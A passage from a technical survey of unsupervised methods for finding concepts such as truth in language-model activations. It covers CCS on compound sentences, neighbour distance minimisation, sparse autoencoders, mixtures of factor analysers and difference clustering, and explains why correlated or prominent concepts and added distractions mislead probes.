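A later experiment tested whether ordinary CCS works on compound sentences. It used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions and each have several correct and incorrect answers. The researcher joined pairs of answers with "and" or "or" and asked whether the result was true or false. There were 1,564 "and" questions, 1,591 "or" questions and 1,634 questions about single answers. The researcher used labels to make "true" the answer to half the questions in each set, because random combinations would make most "and" sentences false. The activations came from Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent over repeated runs.

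| Model and test sentences | CCS trained on single answers | CCS trained on the same type | CCS trained on all types | Logistic regression, same type | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, single | 75.9 | 75.9 | 70.7 | 97.9 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2, "and" | 74.8 | 61.7 | 64.4 | 97.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2, "or" | 63.8 | 61.5 | 58.6 | 97.2 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3, single | 75.9 | 75.9 | 75.7 | 97.7 | 65.4 |
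| Llama 3, "and" | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 97.2 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3, "or" | 61.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 96.9 | 55.1 |

CCS did poorly on "or" sentences in both models, scoring only about two to seven points above random probes. The activations do contain the information needed to classify these sentences, because logistic regression reached about 97% on every type of sentence. For Llama 2, the researcher concluded that probes trained on single answers are unlikely to transfer to compound sentences, but on "and" sentences these probes scored 74.8%, almost as high as on single answers and 13 points above probes trained on "and" sentences themselves. The Llama 3 figures come from only six runs per setting.

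Training on all types together did not help, but this says little about Hänni's proposal. The loss was still the CCS loss, so nothing linked a probe's score for "A and B" to its scores for $A$ and $B$. The researcher suggested adding that link as future work, with the losses

$$\big[p(A \wedge B) - p(A)\,p(B)\big]^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big[p(A \vee B) - p(A) - p(B) + p(A)\,p(B)\big]^2$$

These hold for uncertain statements only if $A$ and $B$ are independent, and two answers to the same question rarely are. If $A$ and $B$ are paraphrases with probability 0.5 each, "A and B" also has probability 0.5, but the first loss pushes it towards 0.25. $L_{\text{and}}$ and $L_{\text{or}}$ do not require independence.

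The researcher blames the weak "or" results on ambiguity, since "A or B" can mean "at least one" or "exactly one". A better test would use sentences for which the two readings agree. The dataset from Bürger and colleagues includes some, such as the claim that Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam. The readings agree here because no city is in both countries.

Supervised work gives some evidence on whether models represent truth consistently enough for these losses to work. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements and tested them on compound ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes ranked true compounds above false ones more often than chance, but did worse on "or" than on "and" for three of the six topics. Transfer to negated statements varied by model. Probes trained on affirmative statements beat chance on negated ones for none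 of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low bar, but the trend suggests that relation-based losses may work better on stronger models than on those available in 2023.

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested a probe trained with the new losses. The closest recent work, *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), checks whether the probabilities models assign to words obey negation, implication, transitivity and mutual exclusion, but it does not probe activations. It rates the informativeness of negation at 1 and of implication at 0.415. These values equal $-\log_2$ of the share of true-false combinations that each relation allows, which is one half for negation and three quarters for implication. By that measure, a probe would need more than two implications to get as much information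 as it gets from one negation.

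## Finding variables without contrast pairs

The methods described so far all start from texts that someone has arranged into pairs, groups, lists or logically related sentences. The arrangement determines which concept a method looks for. Other methods search the activations of ordinary text for variables of any kind, with any number of values. The user learns only afterwards which concepts these variables correspond to.

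| Method | What training optimises | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | How close each activation is to its nearest neighbour within each subspace | A division of activation space into perpendicular subspaces |
| Sparse autoencoder | How well a few directions rebuild each activation | Thousands of directions |
| Mixture of factor analysers | How probable the activations are under a sum of Gaussian distributions | Clusters, each with its own centre and subspace |
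| Difference clustering | How tightly differences between activations cluster | One direction per cluster |

### One subspace for each variable

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) starts from how a model might store a variable with many values. The variable "the previous token" has tens of thousands of possible values, but only one holds at a time, so the directions for these values can overlap. But the previous token and the topic of the text both have values at the same time, so overlapping directions for these two variables would interfere. A model would therefore benefit from storing different variables in separate, perpendicular subspaces.

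They checked this in a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 numbers and then recovers them. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. After training, directions from different groups were perpendicular, while directions within a group overlapped. The separation between groups weakened when each group was inactive three quarters of the time, which meant the two were rarely active together.

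Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) looks for such subspaces using only activations. Suppose an activation has two entries. One variable sets the first entry to 0, 1 or 2, another sets the second to 0, 3 or 6, and there are nine texts, one for each combination. Every text shares its first entry with two others and its second entry with two others, so the distance to its nearest neighbour along either entry is zero. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two variables and has nine different values, and every text is 0.71 away from its nearest neighbour along that coordinate. Small distances are a sign that a coordinate contains one variable, because a mixture of two variables has more possible values than either alone.

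Nearest-neighbour distances can help find the variables even when their variances are equal. If both variables have the values 0, 1 and 2, for example, principal components can mix them, as the contrastive eigenproblem did with directions of equal length. The average nearest-neighbour distance is zero along the original axes and 0.16 along the rotated ones.

For real activations, NDM learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the space, and then cuts the rotated activation $\hat h_n = R h_n$ into $S$ blocks of entries. Each block is a subspace. Training minimises

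$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big\| \qquad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there. A text can have different neighbours in different subspaces, such as one text with the same previous token and another with the same topic. The constraint on $R$ prevents training from reducing the distances by shrinking the whole space.

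Huang and Hahn also give a justification that does not depend on groups of mutually exclusive features. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and one can estimate it from nearest-neighbour distances. The total correlation between the subspaces, which measures how strongly they depend on each other, is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(\hat h^{(s)}\big) - H\big(\hat h\big)$$

A rotation does not change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropies of the subspaces also lowers the total correlation. The loss is only loosely related to these entropies, because the standard entropy estimate uses the logarithms of the distances and gives larger subspaces more weight, and the loss does neither. Huang and Hahn tried adding the logarithm and saw no benefit.

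### Choosing the sizes of the subspaces

The number of subspaces and their dimensions are whole numbers, so gradient descent cannot learn them. Huang and Hahn instead started with many small subspaces and merged them. They divided the 768-dimensional activations of the language model GPT-2 Small into 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions. In the best setting, they trained the rotation for 20,000 steps, then estimated the mutual information between each pair of subspaces every 8,000 steps. Mutual information measures how much information one subspace gives about the other. They divided it by the pair's combined dimension and merged the pairs with the highest values above 0.04. Training stopped when no pair exceeded this threshold. In layer 4, this left 11 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions.

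On the small network with 40 features, the procedure recovered both groups of features and assigned each a six-dimensional subspace. With 160 or 400 features, it came close to doing the same, but the rotation sometimes got stuck and left features from different groups in the same subspace.

Merging rejoins the parts of a variable that needs more than 32 dimensions, but it can also join two variables that are correlated in the text. Huang and Hahn did not test whether NDM separates a city's country from its continent, because they expected NDM to merge the two.

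The starting size also sets a lower limit on the size of each subspace. In Schouten and Bloem's experiment, truth and polarity together took three dimensions. An NDM subspace containing them would have at least 29 more, so the method in this form cannot isolate the kind of concept researchers developed CCS to find. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this problem and say that sentiment, for example, probably needs a much smaller subspace.

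### Tests on known circuits and larger models

Researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 Small solves two simple tasks and which layers hold the necessary information. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

Huang and Hahn ran the model on such sentences and replaced the activation in one subspace with its value from an altered sentence. If the altered information occupies a single subspace, only replacing that subspace's activation should affect the answer. In the war example, they changed the starting year to 1701. Replacing the activation in one 64-dimensional subspace in layer 9 lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, and doing the same in any of the other twelve lowered it by at most 5.4 points.

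They summarised each test with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 when a single subspace accounts for the whole effect. They regard values above 0.6 as good. A partition with one huge subspace would score well simply because of that subspace's size, so they also calculated the coefficient for effects per dimension and per unit of variance. The table averages the three versions. Its "SAE clusters" are subspaces built from a sparse autoencoder, the method described next, and the column for principal components shows the better of two variants.

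| Information | Layer | NDM | SAE clusters | Principal components | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Position of the repeated name | 6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Position of the repeated name | 8 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| The repeated name itself | 8 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
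| Mean | | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The mean of 0.71 is the best of 24 settings, and Huang and Hahn used these same tests to choose between them. A user who does not already know the circuits could not run the tests to make that choice. The median setting scored 0.63. The advantage over SAE clusters does not depend on the choice of setting, since 22 of the 24 beat the best of 13 SAE variants. The mean fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when the training text came from a collection closer to GPT-2's own training data.

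No comparable circuits were available for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, so Huang and Hahn used prompts in which two sources of information conflict. They stated falsely that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for his field. A model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". Replacing Planck's name with an invented one in both the claim and the question leaves the model no field to recall, while replacing it only in the claim means that the prompt no longer gives a field for Planck.

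Qwen normally gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. It did so every time when Huang and Hahn replaced the values in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from the version with two invented names. Replacing the values in the same subspace with those from the other version did not change Qwen's use of the remembered answer. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern. Gemma also had subspaces that affected mainly one source, whereas under the baseline partitions the two effects tended to rise and fall together.

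This is good evidence that the partition follows some real division in the model, although Huang and Hahn caution that a subspace may help select an answer without storing it. The division is also coarse, since 256 dimensions are a sixth of Qwen's activation space.

### Sparse autoencoders and the days of the week

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It computes how strongly each direction is active, $a = \text{ReLU}(Ex)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ to minimise

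$$\|x - Da\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_0$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and $\|a\|_0$ counts how many are active. In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the count. The output is a list of directions that doesn't show which ones belong to the same variable.

The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can favour splitting a concept with $K$ values into separate directions. For example, suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one. The circle has two dimensions, but activity cannot be negative, so covering it with horizontal and vertical directions takes four: right, left, up and down. Monday, on the horizontal axis, needs one active direction, and the other six days need two each, an average of 1.86. A dictionary with a separate direction for each day also reconstructs every activation perfectly, but needs only one active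 direction per day. The sparsity penalty therefore favours this larger dictionary, which splits the variable into seven pieces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls the compact solution global and the split one local, and argues that SAEs can arrive at either.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) recombine the pieces. They group dictionary directions by cosine similarity, rebuild the activations from one group at a time, and look for structure in the result. In the example, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. If the method links all directions with a cosine above 0.5, it links each day to the next, which puts all seven days in one group.

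In GPT-2, this method found circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, with the values in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, it found circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how hard it is to split their dimensions into independent or mutually exclusive parts. Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They found few other structures that they could interpret, and did not know whether the method had missed some or few exist.

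The method seems better suited to ordered values than to unordered ones. Four news topics might lie at equal distances from each other, like the corners of a tetrahedron, so that every pair of directions would have a cosine of −0.33. Grouping by similarity would not put these directions together unless they also shared a common component. The scoring has a similar bias. Engels and colleagues give a set of separate directions for dog breeds as an example of a feature that can be split, so such a concept would get a low score.

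Interventions show that the circle affects the model's answers. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and moving the activation to another day's place on the circle shifted its answer accordingly. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. It also worked with the plane found by the SAE, although fitting the circle within that plane required knowing the day in each question.

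Studies disagree on whether the circle represents time as continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests that it does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found evidence against this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. When they moved activations around the circle in equal steps, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Moving activations along the circle also barely changed the model's predicted departure hour for a train, while moving them in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

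The day of the week therefore behaves like a variable with seven separate values. A probe with one output per day fits it better than a probe that predicts an angle. The SAE's local solution also loses less than we would expect from the circle.

### A separate subspace for each region

NDM uses the same subspaces for every text, but some variables only exist in certain texts. A text has a film genre only if it is about films. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, therefore divide activation space into regions and look for variables within each. Their mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, describes an activation in region $k$ as

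$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ span its subspace, $z$ is the position within that subspace, and $\epsilon$ is noise. With $\pi_k$ for the share of activations in region $k$ and $\Psi$ for the variance of the noise, training maximises the probability of the observed activations under

$$p(x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(x \mid \mu_k,\; W_k W_k^\top + \Psi\big)$$

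Shafran and colleagues fitted models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used ten dimensions for each region and trained each model on 100 million activations. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ doesn't change the probability, so the fitted model identifies a region's subspace but no particular directions within it.

One region in Llama covers films and television. Moving activations towards its centre made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, and moving them within its subspace favoured narrower groups, such as detective and spy fiction. Genre, a concept with several values, therefore varies within a single region. Emotions are spread over several neighbouring regions, with separate ones for happiness and surprise. Neighbouring regions often share a theme. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared one with at least one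 of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. As with an SAE, a user may therefore have to assemble a concept's values from several parts, and the number of regions affects how finely they divide it.

Whether a variable shows up in the centres or in the subspaces also depends on the variable. In one test on Gemma, Shafran and colleagues searched the MFA for a city's country, continent and language, and for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The centres alone were enough for the facts about cities. For the answer's position, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the subspaces, so keeping only the cluster assignments would lose most of this variable.

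Shafran and colleagues count 96% of an MFA's breakdown of an activation as interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs, weighting each part by its size. The gap comes partly from how they measured it. An MFA breaks an activation into two parts, a centre and a shift away from it. For the shift, human annotators judged whether the nearest activations shared a concept. An SAE breaks an activation into many parts, and a language model judged whether an existing description of each part fitted the text. The SAE test is stricter, because a description can be wrong even when the feature is coherent.

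### Clustering the differences between random texts

CRC-TPC looks for the main direction in the differences within contrast pairs. In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) also use differences, but between randomly paired texts, images or sounds. Each item appears in two subtractions, once on each side. They then group the differences with $k$-means, which assigns each difference to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres and moves each centre to the average of its members. The final centres are the concept directions, and $k$ is the only setting a user has to choose.

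Activations along some directions are near zero for most items and very large for a few. These directions would dominate the distances and produce many nearly identical clusters, so Cornet and colleagues give a difference less weight the more skewed the activations are along it. They also reverse the sign of a difference when this skewness is negative, because they treat a direction and its opposite as the same concept.

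Random pairing makes the problem much harder. Suppose the activations contain ten independent yes-no variables, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". A random pair differs in exactly one of them with probability $10/2^{10}$, or about 1%. Most pairs differ in around five, so the centre of a cluster of differences isolates one variable only if the others average out or are small in comparison. Contrast pairs avoid this because whoever writes them holds the other variables fixed.

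Cornet and colleagues extracted 6,144 directions from each of several models and checked how well they matched known labels. For each class, they fitted a one-variable logistic probe to every direction and kept the lowest cross-entropy, then reported the median over the classes. The table gives some of their results, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA) as the supervised baseline. Lower values are better.

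| Concept (number of classes), model | Difference clustering | Best SAE variant | LDA, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a photo (100), DINOv2 | 0.0055 | 0.0096 | 0.0044 |
| Painting style (27), CLIP | 0.0560 | 0.0558 | 0.0465 |
| Type of named entity (9), DeBERTa | 0.0665 | 0.0775 | 0.0429 |
| Type of named entity (9), BART | 0.2148 | 0.2719 | 0.6326 |
| Part of speech (47), Pythia-70M | 0.0133 | 0.0203 | 0.0072 |
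| Sentiment of a film review (2), DeBERTa | 0.6849 | 0.6836 | 0.6394 |
| Sentiment of a film review (2), BART | 0.5974 | 0.5547 | 0.3473 |

Difference clustering had the lowest loss of the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks. LDA usually did better, but it did poorly on named entities in BART, so it is not a reliable upper bound on performance. Cornet and colleagues suspect that LDA's statistical assumptions fail in that case.

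The losses are hard to compare between rows because even a useless probe has a low loss on rare classes. The sentiment losses are easier to interpret: a probe that gives every review a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so none of the unsupervised methods found a direction on DeBERTa that carries much information about sentiment. Sentiment is the only binary concept in the table and the closest to those researchers have tested CCS on.

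The multi-class results also come from treating each class as a separate yes-no question. A direction for nouns and a direction for verbs may both match the labels well, but the method does not show that noun and verb are values of the same variable.

### Attaching names

With the methods in this section, the user gets a collection of subspaces, directions or clusters and must work out what each one represents.

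One way to find variables without contrast pairs is to use labelled examples. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compare ways of representing concepts such as animals and countries, including methods trained without labels, like SAEs and MFAs. But to find the parts that represent animals, they need texts that mention animals and texts that don't. They keep the SAE directions whose activity best agrees with these labels, and also use labelled examples to select the MFA region.

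Using labels to choose a direction or region takes far more information from them than orienting a CCS probe, which takes a single bit. Choosing one of 6,144 directions takes up to 12.6 bits, and choosing one of 32,000 regions takes up to 15. When there are few labels, a direction can also match them by chance. If 6,144 directions each divided ten texts at random into two groups, about twelve would match the labels perfectly in one orientation or the other. The chosen direction therefore needs to be tested on examples that were not used to choose it.

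After naming a variable, a user still has to name its values, which is much easier if they have a known order. If the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, there are 14 ways to label them, because any day can come first and the week can run in either direction. Identifying two neighbouring days settles the rest. Seven unordered values can be labelled in 5,040 ways, and the user has to identify six of them.

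The other way is inspection. Huang and Hahn took an activation, searched about 1.2 million others for those pointing in a similar direction within the same subspace, and read the texts they came from. In layer 4 of GPT-2, they could interpret nine of the 11 subspaces. Five held the most recent tokens, and the other four held the previous token, the position in the text, the topic, and whether a token had occurred before. In layer 9, four of the 13 subspaces had no clear meaning. A subspace can matter even if inspection doesn't reveal its meaning. In layer 8, the subspace that carried the position of the repeated name resembles those they could not interpret elsewhere, and they recognised its role only because they already knew the circuit.

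Reading examples works for concepts that are visible in the text, such as position, topic or the word "not". Truth is harder to identify this way, because the reader has to notice that the texts at one end of a direction are true and those at the other end are false. People cannot do this for questions they cannot answer, just as they cannot label the examples.

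## Why concepts that vary together are hard to separate

Even with carefully built contrast pairs, a probe can find the direction of an unwanted concept instead of truth. The unwanted concept may be correlated with truth in the data, or the model may represent the two concepts along directions that are not perpendicular. The unwanted concept may also be more prominent than truth, even if the two are unrelated.

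Take a set of two-option questions in which one option is always longer than the other. In each contrast pair, one text claims that the first option is right and the other claims that the second is. Let $s_i$ be +1 if the first option is right and −1 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be +1 if the first option is the longer one and −1 otherwise. Suppose that after normalisation the difference between the two activations is

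$$d_i = 2(s_i\,t + h_i\,q)$$

where the vectors $t$ and $q$ represent truth and length. If $s_i$ and $h_i$ both average zero and have correlation $r$, then

$$\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top = tt^\top + qq^\top + r\,(tq^\top + qt^\top)$$

The principal components of the differences are the eigenvectors of this matrix. They depend on the correlation $r$, the angle between $t$ and $q$, and the lengths of the two vectors. Any one of these can make the concepts hard to separate.

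### Concepts correlated in the data

Suppose $t$ and $q$ are perpendicular and both have length one. In the coordinates given by $t$ and $q$, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ r & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are $t+q$, with eigenvalue $1+r$, and $t-q$, with eigenvalue $1-r$. For any $r$ above zero, the top component is therefore an equal mixture of truth and length.

The projection of $d_i$ onto $t+q$ is proportional to $s_i + h_i$. When the right option is also the longer one, the two terms have the same sign and the probe answers correctly. This happens in a share $(1+r)/2$ of the questions. In the rest the terms cancel, and the probe has to guess. Its accuracy is

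$$\frac{1+r}{2} + \frac12\cdot\frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{3+r}{4}$$

By symmetry, it predicts which option is longer with the same accuracy.

| Correlation $r$ | Right option is the longer one | Accuracy for either concept | Top eigenvalue ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 77.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 95% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 98.75% | 39 |

This probe has no information about truth in the quarter of the questions where the right option is the shorter one, yet its 87.5% accuracy could be mistaken for that of a good truth probe on slightly noisy data. A large gap between the top eigenvalue and the others is supposed to indicate that the pairs isolate a single concept, but here the gap grows as the two concepts become harder to tell apart. DRC gives the same eigenvectors as principal component analysis in this example because the two activations in each pair are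 exact opposites.

When the lengths are exactly equal, even an accidental correlation is enough. Two unrelated yes-no variables typically have a correlation of about 0.03 in a sample of 1,000 questions. Unequal lengths give some protection. If $t$ has length $a$ and $q$ has length $b$, with $a > b$, the top component is tilted away from $t$ by an angle $\varphi$ with

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2rab}{a^2-b^2}$$

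If the two concepts' directions have lengths 2 and 1, a correlation of 0.03 between the concepts tilts the recovered direction by about one degree, and a correlation of 0.5 tilts it by 17 degrees. Without noise, the tilted direction still gives the correct answer to every question, so the tilt can't be detected from accuracy.

CCS handles ties differently, because its confidence loss penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to both texts. For weights of length one and $r = 0.5$, the equal mixture has an average symmetric loss of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for either pure direction. Two directions share the lowest loss, 0.066, one tilted about 14 degrees from truth towards length and the other tilted by the same angle from length towards truth. Which of them CCS finds depends on the random start.

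### Directions that separate and directions that change

A model may also represent two concepts along directions that are not perpendicular. The eigenvectors are always perpendicular, so they cannot match both. The problem also affects concepts that do not differ within a pair, such as the subject the two texts share. Schouten and Bloem illustrate this with two drawings of a two-dimensional activation space. In both, the two texts of each pair differ only horizontally. The shared concept runs vertically in one drawing and at a slant in the other, which is a sheared version of the first (its top is shifted sideways).

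Let $t = (1, 0)$ be the direction for truth and $f = (1, 1)$ the direction for the shared concept. If the shared concept has value $a$, the true text has activation $t + af$ and the false text has activation $-t + af$.

| $a$ | True text | False text | Values along $t = (1, 0)$ | Values along $n = (1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) | −1, −3 | 1, −1 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
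| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |

Turning a false text's activation into that of its true partner requires moving it along $t$. But no threshold along $t$ separates true texts from false ones, because the true text in the top row has a lower value along $t$ than the false text in the bottom row. The direction that separates them is $n$, which is perpendicular to $f$, so values along $n$ don't depend on the shared concept. However, moving an activation along $n$ does change the shared concept. Adding $n$ to the false activation $(a-1,\, a)$ gives $(a,\, a-1)$, which equals $t + (a-1)f$, so the text now counts as true but the shared concept has dropped by one.

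Schouten and Bloem introduce the slanted drawing with a remark about correlated features. In this example, however, the shared concept is uncorrelated with truth, since both texts of a pair have the same $a$. The slant alone makes $t$ and $n$ differ. The usual scoring does not detect this difference, because CCS compares the two texts of a pair, and the true text has the higher value along both directions.

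DRC gives the same directions from the sums within pairs as from the differences, so it cannot return both $n$ and $t$. In the example, if the shared concept averages zero and has variance $v$, the DRC matrix is proportional to

$$tt^\top - v\,ff^\top$$

Its top eigenvector lies between $t$ and $n$, which are 45 degrees apart. It is 13 degrees from $t$ for $v = 0.25$, 32 degrees for $v = 1$ and 41 degrees for $v = 4$. The direction DRC finds therefore depends on how much the shared concept varies.

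RRC also gives a single direction, which in this ideal case is exactly $n$, because the sums cancel completely along $n$ and nowhere else. CRC-TPC gives exactly $t$, because every difference is a multiple of $t$. Together, the two methods would thus supply both directions. But real pairs differ in more than one respect, and CRC-TPC then easily picks up other variation, as it did at the full stop.

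With labels, one can estimate $t$ by subtracting the average activation of false texts from that of true ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced this as mass-mean probing and reports that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. The shared concept averages out unless it is correlated with truth, in which case the estimate tilts towards $f$.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that the distinction matters in practice. They added different directions to the activations of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and measured its accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Accuracy was 25.7% with no direction added, 25.8% with a random direction, 26.2% with a CCS direction, 27.0% with the weights of a supervised probe and 28.8% with the difference between averages. We would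 expect this order if the difference between averages is closer to $t$. But the gains are small, and the difference between averages also changed the model's predictions more overall than the probe weights did, so it may have worked better partly because the intervention was stronger.

### A more prominent concept

When $r$ is zero and the directions are perpendicular, each eigenvector points along one concept's direction, and the concept with the longer vector comes first. Schouten and Bloem found a case of this in COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two statements is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. DRC's top eigenvector predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. They read the examples with the most extreme values to find out what it represented instead.

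In one question, the task is to pick the effect of "The host served dinner to his guests." The text with the answer "His guests went hungry" had a value of 3.2, and the text with "His guests were gracious" had −2.3. In another, the task is to pick the reason a woman filed a restraining order against a man. The text with "The man stalked her" had 3.3, and the text with "The man called her" had −2.5. The unpleasant option had the high value both times, although it is the wrong answer to the first question and the right answer to the second. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the eigenvector tracks sentiment.

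The second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the 68% of the best of 30 CCS runs. Principal components show the same pattern, with 54% for the first and 71% for the second. So the activations contained a usable truth direction, but sentiment ranked above it despite being almost useless for predicting the answer. The evidence that the first eigenvector represents sentiment is a few striking examples, since Schouten and Bloem did not measure how well it predicts sentiment. Without labels, a user also could not have used accuracy to tell that the second eigenvector was the better choice.

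### Why the CCS loss cannot decide

One might hope that the consistency condition in CCS favours truth over sentiment or length. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it does not. Their first theorem takes any yes-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Define a probe by

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the question. The two outputs always sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero as well. The probe's average estimate $\tilde p_i$ is $h(q_i)$, so it answers "Yes" exactly when the number of words is even. Its loss is the lowest possible.

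The second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1 and uses the symmetric loss. Any such probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. On each question where the probe disagrees with the chosen answers, replacing both of its outputs $p$ by $1-p$ flips the answer and leaves the loss the same, just as reversing the whole probe does. All $2^n$ possible sets of answers to $n$ questions can therefore be reached with the same loss.

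The theorems do not require the probe to be linear, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems show only that such probes exist, not that training finds them. As with rankings, requiring a linear probe rules out few properties when the training set is small. With a larger training set, it rules out most properties, but not those that the model represents along their own directions. Training then tends to find the most prominent of these.

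### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to prompts. Their models were Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained each probe from 50 random starts.

The simplest experiment added "Banana" to the end of both texts in the contrast pair for a random half of the film reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, every unsupervised method fell to 50% accuracy at predicting the sentiment of the review. Principal components and clustering into two groups sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy and the others did not, although the runs differed only in their starting point.

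The word affects the probe through its combination with the answer before it. Both texts of a pair end in the same word, so a direction for "Banana" alone cancels in the difference between them, but a direction for the combination remains. Along this direction, "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed" are on one side, and "positive. Shed" and "negative. Banana" are on the other. In the formula for $d_i$, $h_i$ stands for the word and $q$ for this combination. Truth is a combination of the same kind, between the answer in the text and the content of the review.

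On DBpedia, the dataset of topics, however, the right answer was still more prominent than the added word in Chinchilla, and principal components mostly found it. The fine-tuned T5 was also more resistant to the distraction. The theorems apply equally in all these cases, so the different outcomes must come from differences in prominence.

A more natural version adds a person's opinion. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews and includes a randomly chosen statement that she thinks the review is positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For Chinchilla and the original T5, one mention of her view was enough, while the fine-tuned T5 needed several emphatic repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may instead detect whether the last word of the text matches the word in the statement about Alice.

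In another experiment, the probe had no matching word to rely on. The prompt shows Alice classifying texts by topic and states that she always gives a wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. For Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies and mostly right answers for everything else. Principal components and clustering still gave the right answers, as did the methods on the fine-tuned T5. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the explicit-opinion experiment, but more worrying, because nothing in the individual test text marks the answer as Alice's.

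Even without an added distraction, the wording of the prompt affected performance. On TruthfulQA, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. A method that had found the model's knowledge should not need this instruction. The differences between prompts were less systematic for the two T5 models, and the original T5 mostly stayed at chance.

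Farquhar and colleagues use logistic regression to show that the right answers remain linearly readable despite the distractions. But they report its accuracy on the training data, where a probe with so many weights can do well by overfitting. Their plots are better evidence. In the plots for the film reviews, the activations group by the added word or opinion, and within those groups they also group, less distinctly, by sentiment.

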